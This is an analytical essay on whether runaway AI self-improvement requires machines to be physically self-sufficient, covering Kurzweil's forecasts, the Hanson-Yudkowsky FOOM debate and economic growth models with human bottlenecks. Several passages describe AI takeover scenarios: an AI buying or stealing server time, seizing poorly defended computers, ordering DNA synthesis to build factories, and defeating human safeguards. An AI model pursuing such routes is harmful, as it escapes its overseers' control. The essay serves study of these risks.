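Desktop factories might not have made machines self-sufficient anyway. Kurzweil wrote that nanotechnology could manufacture products without copying itself. In 2006, he also endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, that researchers should not develop devices able to reproduce in nature beyond human control. But he made an exception for defence, because he thought an "immune system" of tiny robots, built to stop hostile ones, would eventually have to reproduce. In The Futurist's *Nanofactories, Gang Wars, and “Feelies”* (2006), the Australian writer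 Damien Broderick expected people to cheaply copy the means of production themselves and worried that anyone could then make weapons.

Kurzweil's forecasts about computing have done better than those about manufacturing, but they were also too optimistic. He predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2020. That year, Nvidia released a $699 graphics card that performed about 30 trillion standard calculations per second. That is roughly 4 × 10¹³ for $1,000, less than 1/200 of the forecast. AI programs can often use less precise arithmetic, which narrows the gap to about thirtyfold. At one doubling every sixteen months, the hardware was between six and eleven years behind the forecast.

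Kurzweil's own later figures also show slower growth than he predicted. He calculates that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, whereas doubling every year would have multiplied it by about 260,000 by 2023. An 11,200-fold increase is still extraordinary, but he had described yearly doubling in 2005 and had predicted that the doublings would speed up. He nevertheless writes that the world has "kept on schedule for the Singularity".

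| Forecast | Date he gave | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer reaches 10¹⁶ calculations per second | About 2010 | Japan's K computer reached it in 2011 |
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2020 | Missed by a factor of about 30 to 200 |
| Scientists have effective models of the whole brain | Mid-2020s | Missed |
| Table-top devices make almost any product | 2020s | Nobody has built one |
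| A computer passes a demanding Turing test | 2029 | Still open |
| Singularity | 2045 | Still open |

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has held up best. He notes that a 2018 survey of AI experts put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060. By May 2022, forecasters on Metaculus had moved to his date, and later they at times expected it as early as 2026. Metaculus's list of AGI questions (July 2026) gave August 2028 for a weak form of general AI and October 2032 for a stronger one. His most important prediction about machine thinking now looks close to the middle of the range, but his prediction about machine production, on which physical independence depends, does not.

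### Whether merged people would direct the process

Kurzweil expected people to be part of the machine intelligence that drives progress. In 2005, he predicted that robots the size of blood cells would enter the brain through its capillaries and connect neurons to computers. In 2024, he predicted that people would link the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. Even the thousand fast scientists in his illustration have "primarily nonbiological brains". The redesign cycle could therefore include enhanced people even if it moved too fast for anyone unenhanced to keep up.

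Those people might be part of the system without directing it, as with the networks and interfaces that Vinge described. Kurzweil expected the artificial part of human intelligence to at least double every year while the biological part stayed the same. If the two start equal, the biological part would be less than a thousandth of the whole after ten years and about a millionth after twenty.

A small part can still direct a larger one, as a pilot steers an aircraft with engines far stronger than she is. Suppose the artificial part of an engineer's mind tests a thousand designs per second. Her neurons are too slow to judge them all, but she could choose a goal in the morning and reject the result in the evening. She would still be directing the research, even though machines did almost all of it. If she can't evaluate the result and accepts whatever the artificial part recommends, she no longer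 directs very much. Kurzweil didn't say in 2005 or 2006 which of these two outcomes he expected.

Kurzweil's definition of "human" partly hides the difference. He wrote that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", because they would come from human civilization. By that definition, a world run entirely by machines would still be under human direction, whether or not anyone alive today had a say in it.

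J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, saw a related weakness. In The Futurist's *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), he wrote that Kurzweil "finesses" the problem of runaway AI by assuming that engineers would model it on human brains, with human morals built in. Hall expected engineers to take a shortcut that lacked this safeguard, and thought that AI would arrive before scans could show individual neurons. He was right that AI would come first. Today's systems learn a great deal about human values from human writing, but that doesn't guarantee that they act on them.

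Hall's own example is the corporation, and it doesn't require people to merge with machines. Corporations already used decision systems whose methods no manager understood, and he thought it a short step to systems that made better decisions than the managers. For him, the singularity comes when intelligences much greater than ours control so many essential processes that people can't predict what happens next. A company could hand over its direction to such systems while its employees still did all the physical work.

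Kurzweil expected people to reach the singularity through "a great many small steps", each seemingly harmless, rather than through a single decision to hand over control. In the Edge talk, he described these steps as the next products of ordinary companies. A firm such as Sun Microsystems, then a large computer maker, would go out of business if it stopped making more powerful machines. This fits an accelerating process, since the steps can be small and still come faster and faster. People could also direct each step without anyone directing where the steps lead.

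In *Techno-Utopia and Human Values* (2006), published in The Futurist, the Australian social researcher Richard Eckersley asked who decided on this future, if it is humanity's destiny. He answered that technology itself might be the planner one day, "but not yet". He argued that people hadn't chosen it either, because few of those he had surveyed wanted it. In *Ray Kurzweil Responds to Richard Eckersley* (2006), Kurzweil defended modern medicine and communication against what he took to be nostalgia, but he didn't say who decides.

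The futurist John Smart came closer to an answer in The Futurist's *Technology and Human Enhancement* (2006), where he described people as "selective catalysts, not absolute controllers" of technological change. A catalyst speeds up a reaction without fully determining its outcome. Smart also doubted that biotechnology could push people beyond their natural limits. That doubt affects only part of the merger, because Kurzweil relied mainly on artificial additions to the brain.

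Kurzweil probably overstates how helpless companies are. He himself supported giving up some dangerous technologies, such as devices that reproduce in the wild, and he praised the safety rules biologists agreed on after a conference at Asilomar, California. If researchers can keep to such agreements, competition doesn't determine every step. But these agreements covered narrow risks, and it would be much harder to get every company to stop improving its main product.

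He was more pessimistic about controlling the result, writing in the 2006 essay that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled". In *two questions for Ray Kurzweil* (2006), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard quoted a similar passage from the 2005 book, in which Kurzweil argues that a greater intelligence will always get around the safeguards of a lesser one. Hibbard asked whether designers could avoid the problem by building AI that values human happiness and so has no motive to get around the safeguards. Kurzweil assumes that intelligence is enough to defeat any safeguard, including cutting off the machines' supplies, so his argument does not require machines to be physically self-sufficient first.

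In the Edge talk, he nonetheless predicted that people who refused enhancement would hardly notice the singularity. The machines would appear to them as "transcendent servants" and would meet all their needs with a tiny fraction of their capacity. In that world, unenhanced people depend on machines they cannot follow or control, and they have to trust the machines to stay friendly.

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil presents the merger as the reason AI will be an extension of people instead of a competitor. But he also predicts that engineers will build the necessary brain interfaces "aided by superhuman AI". Superhuman AI would therefore exist before the merger, so the merger couldn't keep people in charge of it during that time. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 and good interfaces take until the late 2030s, machines could have most of a decade to redesign themselves. During those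 years, people would have to direct them by giving instructions, checking results and switching machines off.

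## The argument from the division of labour, from 1999 to 2013

Kurzweil's desktop factories would have freed machines from needing the worldwide network of mines, plants and shippers that supplies them today. The economist Robin Hanson thought that futurists were much too quick to assume that machines could do without this network. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), he argued that they share a bias toward autarky, which means producing everything one needs without trade.

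### Why futurists imagine independence

Hanson's argument starts with the history of production. A living cell makes most of what it needs, a body requires little more than food, water, air and some warmth, and for most of human history a small tribe could largely supply itself. In the last few centuries people have specialized instead, first within towns, then between regions and finally across the world. A product may now contain parts from several distant places, made with materials from still other places. Hanson held that the gains from specialization far outweigh the cost of moving all these goods.

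The division of labour produces new ideas as well as cheap goods. Specialists who work close together are much better at improving their specialty, and each part of the world builds on advances from the others. Hanson's example was the design of smaller chips, which keeps getting harder, but a richer world can spend more on it. When regions had little contact with one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly. A group that withdrew from trade would therefore lose other people's inventions along with their products.

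Hanson suggested that futurists overlook this because human minds evolved in self-sufficient tribes and still picture the ideal community as self-sufficient. That is a guess about psychology, and people with a bias can still be right about the future. He admitted that critics and futurists can each explain the other's beliefs this way, so the economic part of the argument has to be judged on its own merits.

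Hanson found the bias in six visions of the future. Two, anonymous digital credentials and privately chosen law, have little to do with machines. Space colonies are the simplest of the other four. Lifting anything into orbit costs so much that a colony would have to make nearly everything itself. He pointed out that self-sufficient colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier, yet hardly anyone wants to build those.

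In *Import Substitution Is a Harsh Mistress* (2021), the statistician Cosma Shalizi later worked out what such a colony would be like. Existing machinery depends on Earth's gravity, air, water and room for waste, so engineers would have to redesign it. The colony would have few customers to share the cost of the redesign, and perhaps only one producer in each industry. Its people would endure long hardship to make worse versions of goods Earth already had.

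The next vision was engineer Eric Drexler's proposed general-purpose nanofactory, a refrigerator-sized machine that could build any ordinary product, including copies of itself, from a few standard chemicals. Hanson estimated that manufacturing made up about 15 percent of GDP, including about 5 percent for physical capital. Precise control of atoms would directly cheapen only the physical capital. To save most of the other 10 percent, a single device would also have to handle quality control, waste and errors for every possible product without human help, which would require AI far beyond anything that existed. Even free manufacturing would directly save at most 15 percent of the economy's spending, though it might also lead to new products.

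Hanson had similar doubts about AI. Software was cheap to copy but hard to adapt to new circumstances, while workers were expensive, but their common sense let them adapt. Firms therefore used computers for calculation and people for tasks that needed broad knowledge. A program that could pass the Turing test would also need broad knowledge, and Hanson saw little prospect of such a program soon unless someone managed to copy a human mind into a computer.

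The last of the four was what Hanson called a local singularity, in which one small group or machine outgrows the rest of the world through its own advances. He identified two assumptions behind it. The first is that progress in the group's field depends only on advances in that field, which a few researchers can keep producing at will. The second is that great progress in that field is enough to let the group take over the world. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology.

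He thought the world economy might speed up again. It had been doubling about every fifteen years, compared with every thousand years before the industrial revolution and every 200,000 years before farming. But he noted that the parts of the modern economy grow together. His argument therefore supports only a narrow version of the causal claim, in which independence is required for a takeoff by one group but not for a takeoff by the whole economy.

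Hanson thought people could build self-sufficient systems but would mostly choose not to, because small connected groups remain far more capable than small isolated ones. Some will still give up a lot for independence. Governments, for example, spend extra to make weapons at home so that no foreign supplier can cut them off in a war. An AI system that expected its suppliers to turn against it would have the same reason to accept slower growth in return for security.

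### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the local singularity in a long series of blog posts, which they republished in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local increase in ability, in which an AI becomes far more intelligent than anything else within weeks or hours.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools. It keeps the main improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly expand and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the tools did not seem to make the team radically more productive,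 even at improving the tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

One team's failure can't show that every such team will fail. People also still had to do the thinking when they used Engelbart's tools, so the tools sped up only part of the work. Yudkowsky doubted that using computers to make better computers could keep the multiplication factor above 1, even if Engelbart had owned a chip plant and a power station.

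Yudkowsky nevertheless agreed with Hanson, in *Total Nano Domination* (2008), about why suppliers matter. A software company has to buy chips from a firm such as Intel and power from an electric company, so its fortunes depend partly on theirs. It can't use its own discoveries to improve the chips or cut the price of power. A group's improvements compound only through the work it does itself, so runaway improvement becomes more plausible as the group takes over more of its supply chain.

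The two men disagreed about whether a future technology would make this easy. Yudkowsky imagined sending two machines back in time. Someone who received a modern computer in 1950, with all its software, probably could not use it to take over the world, because modern computing depends on chip factories that did not exist then. Someone who received a nanofactory with a library of designs might be able to, because the machine could make more nanofactories from ordinary matter and build solar cells to power them.

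Yudkowsky also saw reasons why nanotechnology might arrive gradually. A machine may make 25, 50, 90 or 99 percent of itself and still need an expensive chip from elsewhere, like NASA's lunar factory with its imported parts. By the time one country had a machine that could make all of itself, its rivals might have machines nearly as good, and they would still have nuclear missiles. Even a country with perfect nanofactories would have to design weapons for them to build, and he expected design and debugging to stay hard after manufacturing had become easy.

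He therefore added uploads, human minds running on computers, which could do the design work. Suppose nanofactories already exist and one country has working uploads a day before anyone else. If the uploads think 10,000 times faster than people, they do about a year of research every hour, and they may use the first hour to become ten times faster. The next hour would give them more than ten years of research, so a lead of one day could decide the race.

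Yudkowsky said he didn't really believe in this scenario. He used it to argue that races become less stable as more of the improvement process happens in one place. The scenario assumes that research time is spent thinking. One reader asked how much of that time goes into computer runs and physical experiments, which faster minds might not shorten.

Hanson responded by reposting parts of his 1999 essay. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky pointed out that computers do most of their work on general-purpose processors, even though sending hard tasks to faster specialized chips elsewhere would cost very little. He thought manufacturing might turn out the same way. Hanson wasn't sure, but observed that automatic production need not be local. Different groups could each automate one part and ship the results to one another. Computing has since moved closer to the arrangement Hanson described,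 because people now send many of their hardest tasks to distant data centres with specialized processors.

Kurzweil's desktop factory does without both human workers and an elaborate division of labour, but Hanson's reply separates the two. An economy could do without human workers and still have an elaborate division of labour among machines. A reader commenting on a later repost of Hanson's essay objected that interdependence does people no good if they aren't part of it. Yudkowsky had similarly suggested in 2008 that many AIs might trade improvements, take off together and leave people out. The benefits of trade are a reason to expect connected systems, but not necessarily ones that include people.

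One possible reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at making everything. Shalizi noted that this principle assumes the less productive side exists anyway, so it can't be used to show that a space colony is worth founding. People already exist, so machines might gain something by employing them. But the land and energy that people need to live could be worth more to the machines than that gain.

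### Fermi's reactor and the 2013 paper

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned the dispute into a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or whether each round of self-improvement brings enough gain to sustain the next. Like Turing, he used a nuclear reactor as his illustration, choosing the first one, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical with the fifty-seventh layer of bricks, so the team put control rods in it and later pulled one out a little at a time. After each earlier pull the neutron level rose and then levelled off, but after the last it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

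Yudkowsky gives the reactor's multiplication factor as 1.0006, which is about right, since textbook values for uranium imply roughly 1.0004 for a two-minute doubling time. The reaction grew slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. Without them the factor was only 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. Yudkowsky says that if the immediate neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling time of about a second is more likely for a graphite reactor, but that would still have been too fast to control by hand.

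In AI development, any step that has to wait for the outside world slows growth as the late neutrons did. If every round of improvement required a new chip factory, the process might sustain itself, but each round could still take years. An AI that could improve by rewriting its software or acquiring existing computers would not have to wait. Yudkowsky calls such a system "prompt critical". He also warns that the comparison is limited because an AI, unlike uranium, may look for ways around an obstacle.

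He described three possible outcomes, which he regarded as points on a spectrum.

| Outcome | Multiplication factor | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | Below 1 | Each gain takes exponentially more effort, so improvement soon stalls |
| Combustion | Slightly above 1 | AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and no single system matters much |
| Explosion | Far above 1, with short delays | One system improves enormously before others can react |

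Yudkowsky attributed roughly the second view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. The outcome is still dramatic, since Hanson had predicted that an economy with machine intelligence would take between a month and a year to double.

Yudkowsky's own argument for an explosion relied partly on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so better brains did not seem to become exponentially harder to produce. People have also never been able to use their inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, as an AI could with its own hardware. He called this account of evolution incredibly oversimplified. The evolutionary evidence is also indirect, because the obstacles to improving brains by natural selection may be very different from the obstacles to engineering a better AI.

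Hanson thought there was no small set of secrets to intelligence that one group could discover. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, quotes his view that superintelligent systems would get their abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing power. A small group would have to obtain much of both from other people.

### Buying instead of making

A reader of *Total Nano Domination* asked why a group with nanotechnology would not use resources from the outside world. In the intelligence explosion Yudkowsky described in 2013, the AI does use them. It starts by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing time on other people's servers. Once it is intelligent enough, it emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. The AI becomes physically independent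 at the end, after most of its gain in intelligence. The later steps are very speculative, but the first ones need only an internet connection and either money or hacking skill.

So self-sufficiency seems to be the wrong requirement, even for a local takeoff. A group needs to be able to progress without waiting for other people to progress, and it can do this by buying what it lacks if enough is for sale, delivery is fast and the sellers agree. These conditions can be hard to meet. A system that runs on 1 percent of the world's AI chips can expand its hardware at most a hundredfold by acquiring all the rest, which is fewer than seven doublings. After that, it must improve its software or wait for the chip industry to make more chips.

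A stronger argument for Hanson's view is that trade spreads the gains. In 2008 he listed interdependence among the factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. When firms need inputs from each other, a winner's suppliers gain too. If an AI company suddenly earned ten times as much from each chip, its chip supplier could raise the price to take part of the profit, and could also sell the same chips to the company's rivals.

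But a company can share its profits with suppliers and still keep its technical lead. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post used Google as an example of a firm that takes from the rest of the world without giving back everything it builds. Suppose an AI system's power equals its software efficiency multiplied by its hardware. Over two years, everyone's hardware doubles, the leader's software becomes sixteen times as efficient, and its rivals' software becomes four times as efficient. The leader is then four times as powerful as its rivals. Because they all bought the same hardware, trade did not change the gap.

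Copying would narrow the gap. Hanson's list also included leaks of information and shared standards, which make leaks easier to use. He thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry had less lopsided results than the origin of life, after which one form of life seems to have eliminated all others. Yudkowsky added that a competitor may be able to keep some resources for itself. For instance, the first AI to seize the internet's poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs.

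Copying can prevent a local singularity only if it speeds up along with progress. If rivals copy every advance after four months, the leader can never be more than four months ahead. When software efficiency doubles every six months, a four-month lead makes the leader's software about 1.6 times as efficient as its rivals'. When efficiency doubles every month, the same lead makes it 16 times as efficient, and when it doubles every week, more than 100,000 times.

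### The predictions against later events

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the two men's predictions with the following fifteen years or so.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are hand-written databases of facts, such as the Cyc project, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, copies of human brains or AI written by programmers? | Brain copies, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky |
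| Can AI projects easily share improvements? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Does capable AI need enormous computing power? | Largely yes | No | Hanson |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson probably did a little better overall, though several commenters disagreed. Computing power matters most for the question of independence. Yudkowsky had guessed that an ordinary desktop computer of 2008 could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. If that were right, a few people in a basement might start a takeoff without buying anything unusual. Developers instead made much of their progress by training models on more and more chips, so the leading companies still depend on a worldwide chip industry. One commenter defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that a laptop can run a good language model. However, training the best models takes far more hardware.

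Yudkowsky expected rival AI projects to use such different designs that an improvement to one would do little for the others. Most developers have since settled on the same basic design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help all of them. Some commenters replied that developers still can't simply transfer what one model has learned to another that was trained separately. That may be true, but rivals can close much of a gap by copying methods.

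Recent measurements suggest that they do. Epoch AI, a research organization, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its index of ability was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag in months therefore depends a good deal on how one measures it. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

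Even a lag of eight months means that no company has left the rest of the world behind. This fits Hanson's expectations, although shared methods and copying probably explain it better than trade in goods does. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was predicting what would happen once an AI could sustain its own improvement. The comparison may miss models that companies use only internally.

Hanson did worse on general-purpose AI. In 1999 he suggested that software might become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass a Turing test. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that a single general model had passed one. Their judges chatted by text with both a person and a program for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular human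 persona, the judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. A five-minute test is easier than the one in Kurzweil's forecast for 2029. But few people would say the world's software was much smarter than humanity by 2025, so the order Hanson expected was wrong.

This mistake weakens Hanson's argument about AI more than his argument about supply. He expected firms to keep combining narrow programs with adaptable people because broad knowledge was hard to put into software. General models can now do some of the work that required those people. Developers gave these models their breadth by training them on the writing of millions of people, using chips from an industry as specialized as any he described. A system with broad knowledge could also make better use of the division of labour, since it could compare suppliers, place orders and check deliveries in many fields.

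## Whether growth can run away while people are still needed

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about runaway growth mainly through analogies and historical cases. Economists have an equation for how research produces new technology, and several researchers have added AI to it as a source of research labour. They can then include people in different ways and calculate whether people hold growth back.

### The research model

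The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes how others have adapted it to AI. With its terms slightly rearranged, it is:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if λ is 0.5, it raises the speed by only 41 percent. The exponent β is above zero because people find the easiest ideas first. If β is 0.5 and technology becomes four times as good, the same researchers produce only half the growth rate.

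With a constant number of researchers, growth keeps slowing. Jones explained the steady growth of the past by pointing out that better technology had supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers.

AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, measured as the research labour it gets out of each chip. On a fixed number of chips, doubling A doubles the AI workforce. But by then the easier improvements have been made, so the larger workforce faces harder problems.

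Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, weigh these two effects against each other. The result depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the total research effort put into it. In Jones's notation, r is λ/β. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β.)

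Davidson's earlier report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), also modelled hardware research, rising spending on computing and the period in which AI does only part of the work, according to Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The narrower, software-only question is whether AI progress could run away even if nobody made any more chips.

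If r is 2 and research speed rises in proportion to AI labour, so that λ is 1 and β is 0.5, doubling the total research effort doubles efficiency twice. A single doubling of efficiency therefore requires total effort to grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Each doubling takes 1.41 times as much new research as the one before, but the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes 1.41/2, or about 0.71, times as long.

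If the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months, the second takes 8.5, the third takes 6, and the infinite series takes about 41 months in total. Software would become 1,000 times as efficient in just under 40 months, and all the remaining doublings would fit into the last six weeks.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling, if the first takes 12 months | Time for all doublings |
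|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 512 years | No limit |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 110 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 16 days | 41 months |
| 4 | 0.59 | 3 days | 30 months |

These figures all assume that λ is 1. If researchers get in each other's way, λ is lower. The threshold is still r = 1, but growth above it speeds up more slowly. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, r is again 2, but each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the series ends after 75 months.

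Eth and Davidson start from AI that can do all AI research by itself, so their condition describes what could happen once research no longer needs people. It can't show that growth is unable to run away before then. They also expect a separate, one-time jump in the speed of progress, because soon after such AI exists, companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Even if r were below 1, progress would be much faster than before, although it would gradually slow again.

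### A fixed human share of the work

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. AI learns to do 95 percent of the work 50 times as fast, and people do the rest at their old speed. The project now takes 5 days of human work and 1.9 days of machine work, so research is only about 14.5 times as fast. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 5 days, so research could never be more than 20 times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

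In this case, the need for people does prevent runaway growth. Once the machines' part of the research takes almost no time, better AI hardly speeds up the research as a whole, while the remaining problems keep getting harder. Growth then slows, as it does in Jones's model when the number of researchers stays constant.

But the slowdown comes after a large increase in speed. At 14.5 times the old pace, research that would have taken 30 years takes about two. Ord similarly argues that a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year and many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion. So a fixed human share of the work can prevent runaway growth and still allow a takeoff. How far AI gets depends on how much progress is possible before growth slows.

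The calculation also makes the extreme assumption that extra AI work can't make up for scarce human work at all. Relaxing this assumption changes the result a great deal.

### How easily AI can replace human work

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, divide research into many tasks, some done by AI and some by people. The effect of increasingly plentiful AI labour depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If AI labour becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to human labour, and researchers respond by using 0.5 percent more AI labour for each hour of human labour, the elasticity is 0.5.

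When the elasticity is below 1, the use of AI labour grows more slowly than its price falls. AI labour then makes up a shrinking share of the cost of research, and the human part of the work comes to determine the pace. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Farming, for example, became so productive that it is now only a small part of rich economies, while industries that are harder to improve make up much more.

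Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for the resulting ceiling. If only people can do a share h of the tasks, and AI labour for the others is unlimited, a fixed number of people can produce at most 1/h^(1/(1 − σ)) times as much research as they could alone, where σ is the elasticity. With a human share of 5 percent, the ceilings are:

| Elasticity | Most research possible, compared with people alone |
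|---|---|
| 0 | 20 times |
| 0.5 | 400 times |
| 2/3 | 8,000 times |
| 0.9 | 10 trillion times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The first row matches the limit in the 100-day project. If people no longer do 95 percent of the tasks, they can spend all their time on the other 5 percent and do 20 times as much of it. At higher elasticities, plentiful AI work also makes up for some of the scarce human work.

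Tadepalli notes that models of AI-driven growth usually set the elasticity between 0.5 and 0.67. If those values are right, the need for people would stop the runaway only once research was hundreds or thousands of times as fast as before. At 400 times the old speed, a year of research would take less than a day. However, the values come from data on how machines replace workers across the whole economy, so they are weak evidence about AI research.

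At an elasticity of exactly 1, economists describe research with a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which output is AI labour raised to a power a, multiplied by human labour raised to the power 1 − a. People are still necessary, because without them output is zero. But doubling AI labour multiplies output by 2^a, however much AI labour there already is.

If r is 2, as before, and a is 0.95, doubling the AI workforce makes research 1.93 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Each doubling of efficiency still needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, so it takes 0.73 times as long. If the first takes 12 months, the series of doublings ends after about 45 months instead of 41. With a at 0.75, it ends after 75 months. The doublings stop getting shorter only when a falls to 0.5. The general condition for a runaway is that a times r is above 1.

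Aghion and colleagues reach a similar result for a whole economy, where both machines and ideas accumulate. In one of their examples, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research. Output still becomes infinite in finite time if doubling the stock of ideas, with everything else unchanged, would raise output by more than 41 percent. A step in the published proof was wrong, but Jones credits the economist Phil Trammell with correcting it.

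In these examples, growth runs away even though it would stop if people left, which contradicts the causal claim in its general form. But the Cobb-Douglas formula rests on the strong assumption that a person directing a thousand AI researchers remains just as useful, proportionally, when she directs a billion. That might be true if her job is to choose the goal of the research, since a better goal makes all the work that follows more valuable. It's much less plausible if she has to read and approve every result.

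When the elasticity is above 1, people are helpful but no longer necessary. Aghion and colleagues find that adding more machines can then produce explosive growth, even if no new tasks are automated. However, they consider an elasticity below 1 the natural case for research.

### A human share that keeps shrinking

Aghion and colleagues conclude that if the elasticity is below 1, explosive growth requires machines to do every task. That conclusion holds if the human share of tasks stays fixed. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, instead lets that share shrink as AI improves but never reach zero. In his model, growth can still become infinite in finite time.

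Growth can run away while people are still needed only if two kinds of progress are fast enough. Gains in efficiency increase the AI workforce. Gains in capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, raise the limit that the need for people places on research. Each time total research effort doubles, the AI workforce and this limit must both more than double.

If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research as the last. The ceiling set by people must therefore rise by more than 41 percent with each doubling, or people eventually become the bottleneck. With an elasticity of 0.5, the human share has to shrink by more than 16 percent per doubling, for example from 5 percent to less than 4.2 percent. With an elasticity of 0, it has to shrink by more than 29 percent, to less than 3.5 percent.

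Growth can't run away if only efficiency or only capability improves. If only efficiency improves, AI gets better at the tasks it can already do, but growth is then limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

Tadepalli separates quantity from quality because the standard model treats them as interchangeable. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and a large number of mediocre AI systems might have the same limitation.

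Aghion and colleagues also consider a human share that shrinks toward zero, but they get steady exponential growth instead of a runaway. In their model, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year, whereas in Tadepalli's they do so with each given improvement in AI, so automation speeds up when AI progress does.

His result depends on the human share continuing to shrink. The last few tasks might be unusually hard to automate, or the law might reserve them for people, for example by requiring a person to approve each new system before release. If people always kept 1 percent of the tasks and the elasticity were 0.5, research could never go more than 10,000 times as fast as it would with people alone. That limit would keep growth from running away indefinitely, but it's hard to see how it would prevent a takeoff.

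### A human delay in every generation

In all these models, each improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a company has to train a new AI model, test it and put it to work before the model can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

Suppose again that r is 2 and each doubling of efficiency is one generation. At the end of each generation, people spend a month testing the new system and deciding whether to use it. The machines' work still adds up to 41 months, but the human review adds a month per generation, so the total time has no limit. Ten doublings take 50 months, 20 take 61 and 100 take 141. Efficiency eventually passes any level you choose, but it never becomes infinite on a particular date, so there is no singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

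Growth is still enormous. As the machines' part shrinks to almost nothing, efficiency settles into doubling once a month, or about 4,000-fold a year. If people's part took six months instead of one, efficiency would grow only fourfold a year. The strict definition treats these two cases alike, although the machines would be much harder to keep up with in the first.

Under Ord's singularity theorem, growth reaches a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains per generation add up to an infinite one. If every generation includes a fixed delay, larger gains can't produce a singularity, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

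Generations can also keep getting shorter without shortening fast enough to produce a singularity. Suppose the first takes 12 months, the second 12/2, the third 12/3 and so on. A million generations take about 14 years, but the total time grows without limit as generations are added. If the nth generation takes 12/n^1.01 months instead, a million generations take about 13.5 years, and infinitely many take about 100. Only the second process leads to a singularity, yet the two look nearly the same for more than a decade. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity.

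If ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the next, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than any exponential without approaching a singularity. Ord considers this the default for self-improving AI, since a singularity requires the time between generations to shrink toward zero. According to Ord, Kurzweil also preferred a model without a strict singularity, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

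Even an infinite measurement may reflect only a limited ability. If the average time between a machine's errors becomes infinite, the machine has stopped making errors on the tasks measured, but it could still be unable to do others.

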